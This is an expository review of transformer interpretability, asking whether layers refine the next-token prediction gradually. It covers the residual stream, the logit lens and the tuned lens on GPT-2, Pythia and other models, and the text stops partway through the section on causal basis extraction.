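# Do Transformer Layers Refine Gradually? Lens Decodings, Layer Similarity, Layer Swapping and Depth as a Distance

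## The residual stream and the idea of gradual refinement

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that turn text into predictions by passing vectors (lists of numbers) through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives and passes the sum on, and in practice the vectors at neighbouring layers are similar. Gradual refinement, or iterative inference, is the hypothesis that this running sum contains a prediction from early on and that each layer improves that prediction slightly. The older, competing view of deep networks is that each layer builds a new and more abstract description of the input from the previous layer's description.

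Which of these pictures is right matters in practice, for example to anyone who wants to read a model's intermediate predictions or remove layers to save computation. It also bears on the theoretical question of whether the number of layers between two points in a network behaves like a distance.

### From a token to a prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, it assigns each of them a probability of being the next token. GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, which means the computation at each position can use that position and earlier ones, but not later ones.

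The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) describes the model's work in three steps. First, an embedding table converts each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers. Then 48 layers modify this vector in turn, without changing how many numbers it contains. Finally, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts the final layer's output into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

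Every layer has two parts. Attention computes, for each position, a weighted mixture of information from that position and the earlier ones, and it is the only place where information moves between tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the standard modern layer as follows, with $h_l$ for the vector after $l$ layers and $h_0$ for the embedding:

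$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l .$$

If $F_l(h_l)$ stands for everything the layer adds, $a_l + m_l$, the whole layer shrinks to

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l).$$

Each layer adds its output, $F_l(h_l)$, to $h_l$ rather than replacing it, so a layer can erase something only by adding its negative. After all $L$ layers, the final vector is $h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + \dots + F_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$, the embedding plus the sum of the layers' outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this running vector as a channel that layers read from and write to. Researchers call it the residual stream, and its value after $l$ layers, $h_l$, is a hidden state.

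"Norm" in these equations is a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard length before the layer uses it, without rescaling the residual stream itself. Some transformers normalise after the addition instead, which rescales the stream at every layer. Normalising first is by far the more common design among leading models, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, regard it as the more clearly iterative one.

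### Comparing predictions and comparing vectors

Three measures come up constantly in this field. Two of them apply to probability distributions and one to vectors.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts actual text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct next token at three positions in a text. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1, 2 and 3, and their average is 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 4, so the model did as well as one choosing evenly among four candidates. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary has a perplexity of 50,257. The average negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces.

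KL divergence compares one distribution with another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same tokens,

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

in bits (natural logarithms give nats). Say the model's final distribution $p$ gives "tea" and "coffee" one half each, while a distribution $q$ from halfway up the stack gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.74 bits. With the roles exchanged it is 0.53 bits. KL divergence is therefore not symmetric, and it also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. This caught out nostalgebraist, who had described GPT-2's prediction as jumping away from the input in the first layer and then converging smoothly on the output. A later addition to the post withdrew the picture of a path, on the ground that KL divergence measures distance in no space at all.

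The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Perpendicular vectors score 0, and vectors pointing in opposite directions score −1. Length doesn't affect the score, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) score exactly 1. This suits transformers because the normalisation step discards most of the information about length before each layer computes anything, so an update matters mainly through the angle by which it turns the stream.

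The angle by which an update turns the stream depends on the stream's length. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but turns a stream of length 50 by only 1.1 degrees. Since every layer adds to the sum, the stream tends to grow, and later layers change its direction less unless their outputs grow too. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls this a dilution of each layer's contribution. Some of the similarity between neighbouring layers therefore comes from adding small updates to a long stream, and would exist even in a network that refined nothing.

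As a remedy, the same team proposes that each layer take a learned weighted combination of all earlier outputs instead of the plain sum. Kimi (2026) lists this scheme as one of the two main architectural changes in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so the simple update equation no longer covers every leading model. DeepSeek's current series is another exception, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a residual stream several times wider than usual, with a learned matrix that mixes its parts from one step to the next. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined the 43-layer Flash version, which has four parallel streams. When they switched off the mixing between streams in the upper half of the network, perplexity on web text rose by only 1.9 percent. Doing the same in the lower half raised it by 41 percent. In the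 upper half, therefore, each stream still follows something close to the plain additive rule, although layers draw on a combination of streams.

### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea of gradual refinement began as an explanation of image classifiers. In 2015 researchers introduced networks in which each block adds its output to its input, or blends the two through learned gates, which made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers. Removing a layer from one of these trained networks often did little harm, although it should have been ruinous if every layer built a new level of description on the one below.

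Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, suggested that a whole group of successive blocks works on a single level of description. The first block in the group produces a rough estimate of a set of features, and the blocks after it improve the estimate without changing what each feature stands for. They made this precise by treating each block's output as an unbiased estimate. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value on which the group converges, then averaged over images

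$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0 .$$

Subtracting this equation for one block from the equation for the next shows that the average update must be zero. The team checked this condition on 5,000 images in a 50-layer residual network. The mean error was close to zero in three of the network's four groups of blocks, and in each group the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth group, the blocks underestimated the features.

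The shrinking spread is weaker evidence of refinement than it looks, because nobody knows the true target $A_i$ and the spread is measured against a stand-in from the end of the group. Even a random walk gets closer to its own endpoint as fewer steps remain. The theory also relies on a feature of image networks that transformers lack. Greff and colleagues placed the boundaries between levels of description where the dimension of the vectors changes, but a transformer's residual stream has the same dimension at every layer. If transformers have such levels, researchers have to find them by measurement.

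A year later, *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) defined refinement in terms of the loss instead of features: a layer refines if it moves the hidden state in a direction that lowers the loss. Belrose and colleagues applied this idea to language models, where the layers refine a prediction of the next token.

### Why training favours steps that lower the loss

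The argument of Jastrzębski and colleagues uses nothing beyond the additive update and a first-order approximation. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss that results from feeding a hidden state $h$ directly into the final output step, whichever layer it comes from. Training acts on $\mathcal{L}(h_L)$, the loss at the top. For a single layer,

$$\mathcal{L}(h_{l+1}) = \mathcal{L}\big(h_l + F_l(h_l)\big) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + F_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l),$$

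where the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the error of the approximation is of the order of the update's squared length. Repeating the step up to the top of the stack gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_j).$$

Training reduces the left side. One way to do this is to make the dot products on the right negative, which happens when the updates point against the gradient. Such a layer resembles one step of gradient descent, the procedure that trains the network, except that it changes the hidden state instead of the weights.

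This derivation has two limits. First, it holds only where updates are small, and in some of the image networks that Jastrzębski's team studied, the first block's output was up to twice as long as the vector it was added to. Second, training constrains only the sum of the dot products, not each one. Dot products of −0.6, +0.2 and −0.6 lower the loss as much as three of about −0.33. A layer could therefore make the immediate prediction worse while preparing something that a later layer uses, and training would not penalize it. Experiments are needed to show whether every layer moves against the gradient.

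Every block in the image networks did so, with a negative cosine between its output and the gradient. The cosine was most negative in the upper blocks and reached about −0.1 at the last block of a 110-layer network. The late blocks had small effects, and many of the images they corrected were borderline cases, in which a shift of less than 10 percent in probability was enough to change the answer. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the early blocks mostly build new representations and the later ones mostly refine them. They also tested literal iteration by making the later blocks of each group share one set of weights. Performance suffered until they gave each repetition its own normalisation settings, so the late blocks are not interchangeable copies of one operation.

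Belrose and colleagues ran the same test on Pythia 6.9B, an openly available language model with 32 layers, using about 16 million tokens of text. At every layer, the cosine between update and gradient was negative at least 95 percent of the time. Its magnitude never exceeded 0.05, but cosines this small can still be meaningful because the vectors, which join the hidden states of a whole passage, have 8,388,608 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. For a baseline, the team compared 250 random vectors in pairs. The 5th percentile of those cosines was about −0.0006, and virtually all the model's cosines were below it.

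The random baseline is lenient, because random vectors spread evenly over all directions, while real hidden states have a few dimensions with very high variance and so can align more strongly by chance. But chance is unlikely to produce the same sign at all 32 layers, which makes the consistent sign the most convincing part of this result.

The size of the cosines is harder to interpret. At −0.05, only 0.25 percent of an update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the other 99.75 percent leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The cosines are small partly because the gradient depends on the token that actually came next, which no layer at that position has access to, so even a perfect refiner would match the gradient poorly. Image classifiers have less of this problem because an image usually determines its label. The test establishes that lowering the loss is one component of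 what each layer does in Pythia, but not how large a component.

### Why the steps might be small

The gradient argument explains the direction of the updates but assumes that they are small. nostalgebraist offers a reason why they would be. Developers usually train transformers with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step and has nearly the same effect as a penalty on the sum of their squares. Suppose getting from input to output takes a total change of size 1, and a layer's update is proportional to the size of its weights. If one layer makes the whole change, the penalty is $1^2 = 1$. If ten layers contribute 0.1 each, it is $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$. If the change is split evenly across all 48 layers of GPT-2, it is 1/48, or about 0.02. Weight decay should therefore favor many small changes over one big one. The additive update also helps, because a layer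 with nothing to contribute only has to output zero, so there is little pressure to change coordinate systems from one layer to the next.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the assumption that the update is proportional to the weights. An MLP passes its input through two weight matrices. If training scales both together, the update grows roughly with the square of the weights. One layer making a change of size 1 then needs weights of size 1 in both matrices, for a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. Ten layers making changes of 0.1 each need weights of about 0.32, for a total penalty of $10 \times (0.1 + 0.1) = 2$. Spreading the change across layers therefore does not reduce the penalty if both matrices scale together. Weight decay may have a more dependable effect through the growth of the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues point out that later layers could compensate for the stream's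 larger norm by growing larger weights, which weight decay discourages.

nostalgebraist also had a reservation. If training spreads change evenly, the early layers ought to look mostly like the input and the late ones mostly like the output, with a slow handover in between. The blogger's own readings of GPT-2's intermediate layers showed the input token largely disappearing after the first layer.

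Measurements on other models also show that the first and last layers differ from the rest. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, computed the angle between successive hidden states in models of the Pythia family. The first and last layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees. The layers in between turned it by small and fairly even amounts, for 99.6 percent of tokens in the 410-million-parameter version. The average turn in these middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers in the model. Csordás and colleagues found a compatible result when they fitted linear maps from the layers of one Qwen model to those of a deeper one trained separately. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the deeper model seems to spread much the same computation over more layers.

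However, small steps need not add up to a smooth path. Liu and colleagues found that the directions of neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, whereas layers moving a prediction steadily along a curve would tend to push in similar directions. They favour an explanation called ensemble averaging, in which many layers supply noisy versions of the same correction and the noise partly cancels in the sum. They concede that the weak correlation alone does not settle the matter, and they base their argument on a comparison with small networks trained under controlled conditions. The gradient test cannot distinguish the two explanations, because updates would point against the gradient on average under both. Ensemble averaging is close to the 2016 version of the hypothesis, with its unbiased estimates and shrinking errors. Liu and colleagues' finding counts against the stronger idea that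 each layer carries the prediction further in the same direction as the last.

Refinement may also be confined to part of the stack. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the size of each layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers. Over much of the first half, the outputs point partly against the existing stream, which erases some of its content, while in the second half they mostly reinforce it. These figures come from only ten mathematics problems, but the pattern resembles the division of labour that Jastrzębski's team saw in image networks.

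### Depth as a candidate distance

Some theories define an abstraction as the information about a thing that stays relevant far away from it. For example, the temperature of a gas matters across a room, but the position of each molecule does not. A neural network has no obvious spatial distance, but its layers come in a fixed order, so a natural candidate is layer separation, the number of layers between two points. Whether this works as a distance depends on what decreases as layer separation grows, and four possibilities are easily confused. Similarity is how closely two hidden states resemble each other as vectors, measured for example by cosine. Progress towards the output is how much closer the prediction gets to the model's final one. It can be large even when the two states are very similar, since a slight turn of the vector may be enough to change the top-ranked token. Causal influence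 is how much later computation changes if someone alters or removes what a layer wrote. Information is how much could be learned about one hidden state from another, however hard it is to extract. For example, a layer that only rotated every vector by the same large angle would greatly reduce cosine similarity without losing any information.

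## Reading intermediate layers with the model's own output matrix

Progress towards the output is the easiest of these quantities to look at, because every transformer already has an unembedding, which normally turns the last hidden state into a prediction. All hidden states have the same number of dimensions, so we can also apply the unembedding to an earlier one and see which words come out. nostalgebraist did this with GPT-2 in 2020 and called the method the logit lens, after the logits, the scores that go into the softmax. A commenter on *interpreting GPT* later pointed out that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before.

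### The method

To use the logit lens, run the model on a text and record the hidden state $h_l$ at the position of interest. Apply the normalisation that normally comes just before the unembedding. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, and apply the softmax:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_l)\big).$$

Decoding the last layer this way reproduces the model's output exactly, so it is a convenient way to check the code. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models say words that their instructions forbid, ran this check for every prompt.

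The model's real output can also be written in terms of $h_l$, by adding up everything the later layers contribute:

$$\text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\Big)\Big).$$

As Belrose and colleagues point out, the two formulas differ only in the sum of later updates, so the logit lens amounts to setting those updates to zero.

Suppose a toy model has no normalisation and a residual stream of only two numbers, which the unembedding uses as the scores for "tea" and "coffee" respectively. Halfway up the stack the hidden state is (2, 1), so the lens gives tea 73 percent and coffee 27 percent. If the remaining layers add (0, 2), the final state is (2, 3) and the percentages swap. The 73 percent for tea is what the network would output if its upper layers added nothing. Training applies only to the final output, so the network never had to produce a sensible answer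 under that condition. We therefore have to test whether the lens gives sensible words partway up.

### What GPT-2's layers decode to

nostalgebraist tried it on the 48-layer GPT-2, using a passage from the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. The earliest layers decoded to nonsense in some places and to shallow guesses in others, such as a word of the right part of speech or style. By the middle of the stack there was usually a good guess, and the distribution then converged on the final one, often getting close to it well before the last layer.

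The wrong guesses in intermediate layers were often reasonable. After "GPT-3, an", some layers gave "enormous" or "massive". After "an aut", the top guess changed from "oreceptor", which makes "autoreceptor", to the correct "oregressive". The lens measures convergence on the model's own final answer, which may be wrong. After "model with 175", the early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, although the abstract continues with "billion".

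This convergence happens earlier than the top guess alone shows. nostalgebraist also tracked how each layer ranked the model's final top guess. In most cases, that token was already near the top by the middle of the network, even where another token still ranked first.

How early the prediction settles depends on the input. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the lens to the 12-layer version of GPT-2. In phrases such as "figure in" and "field of", the correct second word became the top prediction in an early layer and stayed there, while later layers only raised its probability. When the model had to answer a question from several documents, the correct answer first became the top prediction in the middle or later layers. It took the most layers to settle there when the relevant document was in the middle of the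 prompt.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) found that, in the same 12-layer model, the accuracy of the lens's top prediction rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points per layer early on, but by 5 to 6 points per layer in layers 7 to 9. So the predictions improve gradually, but much of the improvement comes in a few layers in the upper half.

Copying a rare word looks different. nostalgebraist took a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice and gave GPT-2 everything before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the lens ranked it low until the very last layers. This is surprising, since a simple rule of continuing any repetition would have given the answer at once. When a text repeated itself many times, the pattern also showed up only in the upper half of the network.

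The earlier "plasma" was available to the attention layers the whole time, so its low rank in the lens doesn't mean that the network had lost it. Kongmanee notes more generally that a correct answer that doesn't appear in the lens output may still be decodable from that layer's hidden state by other means. The lens detects only words encoded in a form that the unembedding can decode, so it can't show that a word is absent.

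### The jump after the first layer

GPT-2's unembedding matrix is the transpose of its embedding table, so applying the lens to $h_0$, before any layer has run, gives almost all the probability to the input token. After one layer, the input token no longer received almost all the probability, and the distribution was already closer in KL divergence to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input.

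nostalgebraist had expected a gradual handover from input to output instead. Part of the explanation for the jump came from a commenter called Gurkenglas, who pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance and that the plots measured it only from the final distribution. The tea and coffee example shows why this matters. There the final distribution was one half each and the middle layer's was 0.9 and 0.1, a divergence of 0.74 bits. If an early layer gives 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence of the final distribution from it is 2.33 bits, so a plotted curve falls by 1.59 bits between the two layers. But the divergence of the middle layer from the early one is only 0.21 bits. The detour through the middle layer comes to 0.95 bits, less than half the direct route. A steep fall in such a curve is therefore not a measure of how far the prediction moved.

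The starting point in GPT-2 is an extreme case of this. The lens on $h_0$ gives nearly every token except the input a tiny probability, and KL divergence penalises tiny probabilities heavily. If the final prediction is almost certain of a word to which the starting distribution gave a probability of $2^{-40}$, the divergence is about 40 bits. Any layer that spreads its probability more evenly will lower the divergence sharply, even if its decoding contains little information about the right answer.

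nostalgebraist redrew the plots to measure each layer from the input, as the commenters Gurkenglas and algon33 had suggested. The jump after the first layer was still quick but far smaller. No value reached 30, the top of the colour scale, whereas values measured from the output had gone well beyond it. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands in later layers, which is high in a vocabulary of 50,257. The first "plasma" in the copying example was especially well preserved. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later positions can copy them, but the pieces "G" and "PT" of "GPT" were not well preserved in the other text, and three commas in the same passage differed greatly in how their ranks changed across layers.

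The shared matrix probably accounts for some of the jump as well. It forces the readout at $h_0$ to be close to the input token, and since a word rarely follows itself, the layers have to move away from that token to predict anything useful. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared versions of OLMo-1B with shared and separate matrices. Sharing biased the matrix towards its role at the output. It also left the first layers further from the final prediction, even with a learned correction to the lens. The distance at the input was about 9.2 bits with a shared matrix and 7.0 with separate ones. Many smaller models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, still share the matrix, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), while DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 keep two. There is no reason to expect the lens to return the input token at $h_0$ in a model with separate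 matrices, so GPT-2's jump may not appear in those models.

### Why the output matrix can read earlier layers at all

It is easy to imagine a network that does exactly what GPT-2 does and on which the lens would be useless. nostalgebraist's thought experiment has each layer rotate the vector in some arbitrary way before doing anything else. Write $Q_l$ for the accumulated rotation after $l$ layers, so that the new network's hidden states are

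$$h'_l = Q_l h_l, \qquad Q_L = I,$$

where the last condition means that the coordinates are back to normal at the top. Each layer undoes the rotation it receives, computes the same update as before, and applies the next rotation. Every prediction stays the same. Since a rotation can always be undone, each hidden state also contains exactly the same information as before. But the lens now computes $W_U\,\text{Norm}(Q_l h_l)$, and the unembedding doesn't know about $Q_l$. In the toy model, a quarter turn takes the halfway state from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The lens would then give coffee 95 percent, where it previously gave tea 73 percent, although nothing about the computation has changed.

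When a lens curve improves steadily with depth, the prediction may be improving, or the representation may be shifting towards the coordinate system that the unembedding uses. The plain logit lens is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

In an actual transformer, large rotations require large updates. A layer can only add to the stream, and to turn a vector by 90 degrees without changing its length, it has to add a vector 1.41 times as long as the original. This fits nostalgebraist's argument that additive updates and weight decay discourage changes of coordinates. However, the argument is weaker for a whole stack than for a single layer. Turning the stream by 2 degrees takes an update only 3.5 percent as long as the stream, and 45 such turns in the same direction add up to 90 degrees. Neighbouring layers could then be nearly identical even if the lower half of the network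 could not be decoded with the output matrix.

Stable coordinates also don't explain why the contents of the middle layers line up with words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review from 2026 that Anthropic invited, offers a possible reason. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" straight away, before it is clear whether they will be needed. Many later computations may use that fact, so it helps if they all find it in the same direction. Almost any direction would do, but the model sometimes has to say the word. Training would then keep nudging the shared direction towards the one the unembedding assigns to "basketball", while other influences would tend to cancel out. The reviewer presents this as a hypothesis and only a partial explanation, since many concepts have no single token to line up with.

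### Where the lens fails

How well the method works depends heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. One workaround was to also run the last layer, so that the lens decodes $h_l + F_{L-1}(h_l)$ instead of $h_l$. This helped only partly, since Belrose and colleagues still got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

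They had similar trouble with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of both models, the top guess was often the input token. In GPT-2, by contrast, nostalgebraist had found that intermediate layers almost never decoded to the input. A lens readout can evidently predict the next word in one model and repeat the current word in another, so the same curve may mean different things in different models.

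Even where the words look sensible, the probabilities may be systematically off. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's distribution over a lot of text and compared it with the average of the model's final distribution. If the lens were unbiased, each token would have the same average probability in both. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages were 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token one sixteenth of its final-layer probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

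This bias matters for gradual refinement because it means a lens curve shouldn't be read as a rational belief that the model updates as evidence comes in. A rational belief doesn't change in a direction that anyone can predict beforehand. A forecaster who says 1 percent today but knows the figure will be about 5 percent tomorrow should already say 5 percent. Suppose the lens at some layer gives "the" an average probability of 1 percent, while the final layer gives it 5 percent and is roughly right. Someone who treated the lens's probabilities as fair odds would charge one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar when the next word is "the". A buyer would make about four cents per ticket on average, without looking at the text. Bets like this are routinely available when the lens is biased by several bits.

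Training doesn't require the middle layers to give calibrated predictions when read this way, so poor calibration there isn't necessarily a flaw in the model. If the later layers always add roughly the same amount to the score for "the", the earlier layers can leave it out without harming the final prediction. The lens omits everything the later layers add, including this regular contribution. Part of the movement in a lens curve is therefore the same for every text and doesn't show how the model refines a particular prediction.

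The bias may also explain some of the early nonsense. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) sorted the top guesses at each layer by how common the words are. With the plain lens, rare words dominated the early layers, probably because most tokens are rare. In GPT-2's vocabulary, 98 percent of tokens fall outside the 1,000 most common, so a readout that picked tokens almost at random would mostly produce rare ones. This would mean that early outputs such as "Garland", which puzzled nostalgebraist, are not the model's guesses. With a learned correction, more than 75 percent of the top guesses at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B came from the ten most common tokens, which are reasonable guesses when the network has processed little context.

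### The plain lens on newer models

Recent work still uses the plain lens widely and typically finds little in the lower layers. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested two models that take speech as input, counting a layer as correct if the model's final token was among the lens's top three. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the score was 40 percent in the middle layers and climbed towards 100 percent from layer 21 onward. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then rose sharply within a few layers. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Omni refines its answer much more gradually than Kimi-Audio.

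*Semantic Gravity Wells* found a similar late rise in a 28-layer model. The probability of the forbidden word stayed near zero up to layer 21, whether or not the model went on to output it. The probability then peaked around layer 25 and fell when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when it did not. In the violating cases where the context most strongly favored the word, it reached 0.86, compared with 0.94 without the instruction. The paper takes the flat stretch to mean that the model had not yet selected a word, but a change of coordinates would also produce a flat curve.

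There is good evidence that coordinates are often the problem. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best of times" to "worst". The plain lens showed the process only in layers 9 to 11, at the end of the stack, while a corrected lens showed it starting six layers earlier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of gap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model. On one prompt, the plain lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" before about 58 percent of the depth, while a lens with a different correction already gave "color" there. In the last few layers, all the lenses agreed.

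Some researchers deal with this by ignoring the lower layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, uses only the last ten layers and treats the result as evidence of what can be decoded, not of cause. The plain lens can also fail in late layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that at layer 27 of a Qwen model, the plain lens scored 0.002 on geography questions, while a corrected lens scored 0.576.

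But correcting the lens doesn't always help. The same study looked at steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change the output, and used lenses to choose the layer at which to add it. On Gemma-2-2B, the plain lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five groups of questions, while the corrected lens did so for only one. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which compares explanations across models, replacing the plain lens with a corrected one made no significant difference, though this was a small exploratory test. Lenses can also give similar totals but disagree about individual cases. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) measured how often the right answer was readable inside a model that had answered incorrectly. The plain lens found it in 23 to 42 percent of failures, depending on the model, and a corrected lens in 33 to 43 percent. Of the failures where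 at least one lens found the right answer, both found it in only 36 to 59 percent.

The results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 also raise a difficulty for gradual refinement that is separate from calibration. On the prompt that produced the fragments, the model had to work out "Mars" in order to answer "red", and in the upper layers the plain lens showed "Mars" and then "red". "Mars" was an intermediate result, not a rough version of "red" or a plausible next word that later layers improved on. A change in the lens's top guess can therefore be a step in a chain of reasoning, and counting every change as a revised prediction would make the computation look more like refinement than it is.

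## Correcting for changes of coordinates between layers

On the prompt about Mars, the plain logit lens gave only word fragments in the lower and middle layers. Two newer methods put an extra map between the hidden state and the unembedding, so that the unembedding can decode a layer whose coordinates differ from the last layer's. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues uses a map trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses the average effect that small changes at a layer have on the final hidden states. The two maps give very different readings of the middle layers, and only the tuned lens's readings look much like gradual refinement.

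### Building the tuned lens

The plain lens leaves out what later layers add on average across texts, and Belrose and colleagues put it back. In the toy model with two scores, the halfway state was (2, 1) and the plain lens favoured tea. If the upper layers add (0, 1.5) on average, the best simple guess at the final state is (2, 2.5), which gives coffee a probability of 62 percent. The first correction is to learn a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer and add it to the state before applying the lens, which gives $\text{LogitLens}(h_l + b_l)$.

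A constant can't undo a rotation, though. In the rotated version of the toy model, the halfway state was (−1, 2), and getting back to (2, 1) takes a quarter turn. Adding (3, −1) would repair this one state but not the others, because a rotation moves each state by a different amount. The few high-variance dimensions of real hidden states can also distort a plain readout, because they are spread unevenly across the layers. The second correction is a matrix $A_l$ that maps the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the final layer:

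$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big).$$

The pair $(A_l, b_l)$ is the translator for layer $l$. It is trained to minimise the average of $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q_l)$, where $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q_l$ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer $l$. The language model stays frozen.

Each translator is trained to match the model's own output, not to predict the word that actually came next. Suppose a hidden state contains a clue that the next word is "coffee", but the later layers don't use it and the model gives "coffee" a probability of only 50 percent. A translator trained on the real text would learn to use the clue and would predict the next word better than the model does. Matching the model's output means giving "coffee" 50 percent as well, so training doesn't reward the translator for using information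 that the model doesn't use.

Training the translators takes little compute. Each one starts as the identity, which makes it a plain logit lens, and then trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set takes less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors. For a model with the dimensions of the 48-layer GPT-2, each layer's matrix $A_l$ has 2.6 million entries, whereas a separate unembedding for that layer would have 80 million. Belrose's team also tried training separate unembeddings, which needed much more training and often ended up with worse perplexity.

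### What the tuned lens shows

The team tested the method on several families of models with up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the plain lens at every layer, and its results varied less between independently trained models. It was also much less biased. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave sensible predictions well below layer 21, where the plain lens had failed. The predictions tended to converge smoothly on the final output, with perplexity falling from one layer to the next.

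Predictions also seem to settle at later layers when the question is harder. Belrose and colleagues counted the layers that Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing, and compared this with how long the model had taken to learn each answer during training. Answers that took longer to learn tended to settle later. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The plain lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of them, and a negative one on two.

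However, predictions can converge on the model's output without becoming more accurate. When the team gave three models a series of examples with wrong answers before a question, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. The later layers moved the prediction closer to the model's final answer, as refinement would, but away from the correct one.

Low bias is also weaker evidence than it seems. By Belrose's measure, a lens that ignored its input and always gave every token its average probability would have no bias. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in roughly the first third of the layers. Removing the constant $b_l$ there made its readout almost the same as the plain lens's, so nearly all of its advantage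 in those layers came from a vector that is the same for every text. The early part of a smooth tuned-lens curve may therefore show only how common each token is.

### Testing whether the model uses the same directions

A trained decoder can pick up on patterns that the model itself ignores. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, a search for the directions in the hidden state that matter most to the lens. It erases a direction $v$ by setting the hidden state's component along $v$ to its average value over the data, and then measures how much the lens's output $f$ changes:

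$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big],$$

where $r(h,v)$ is the hidden state after the erasure. The search first finds the direction with the largest $\sigma$, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

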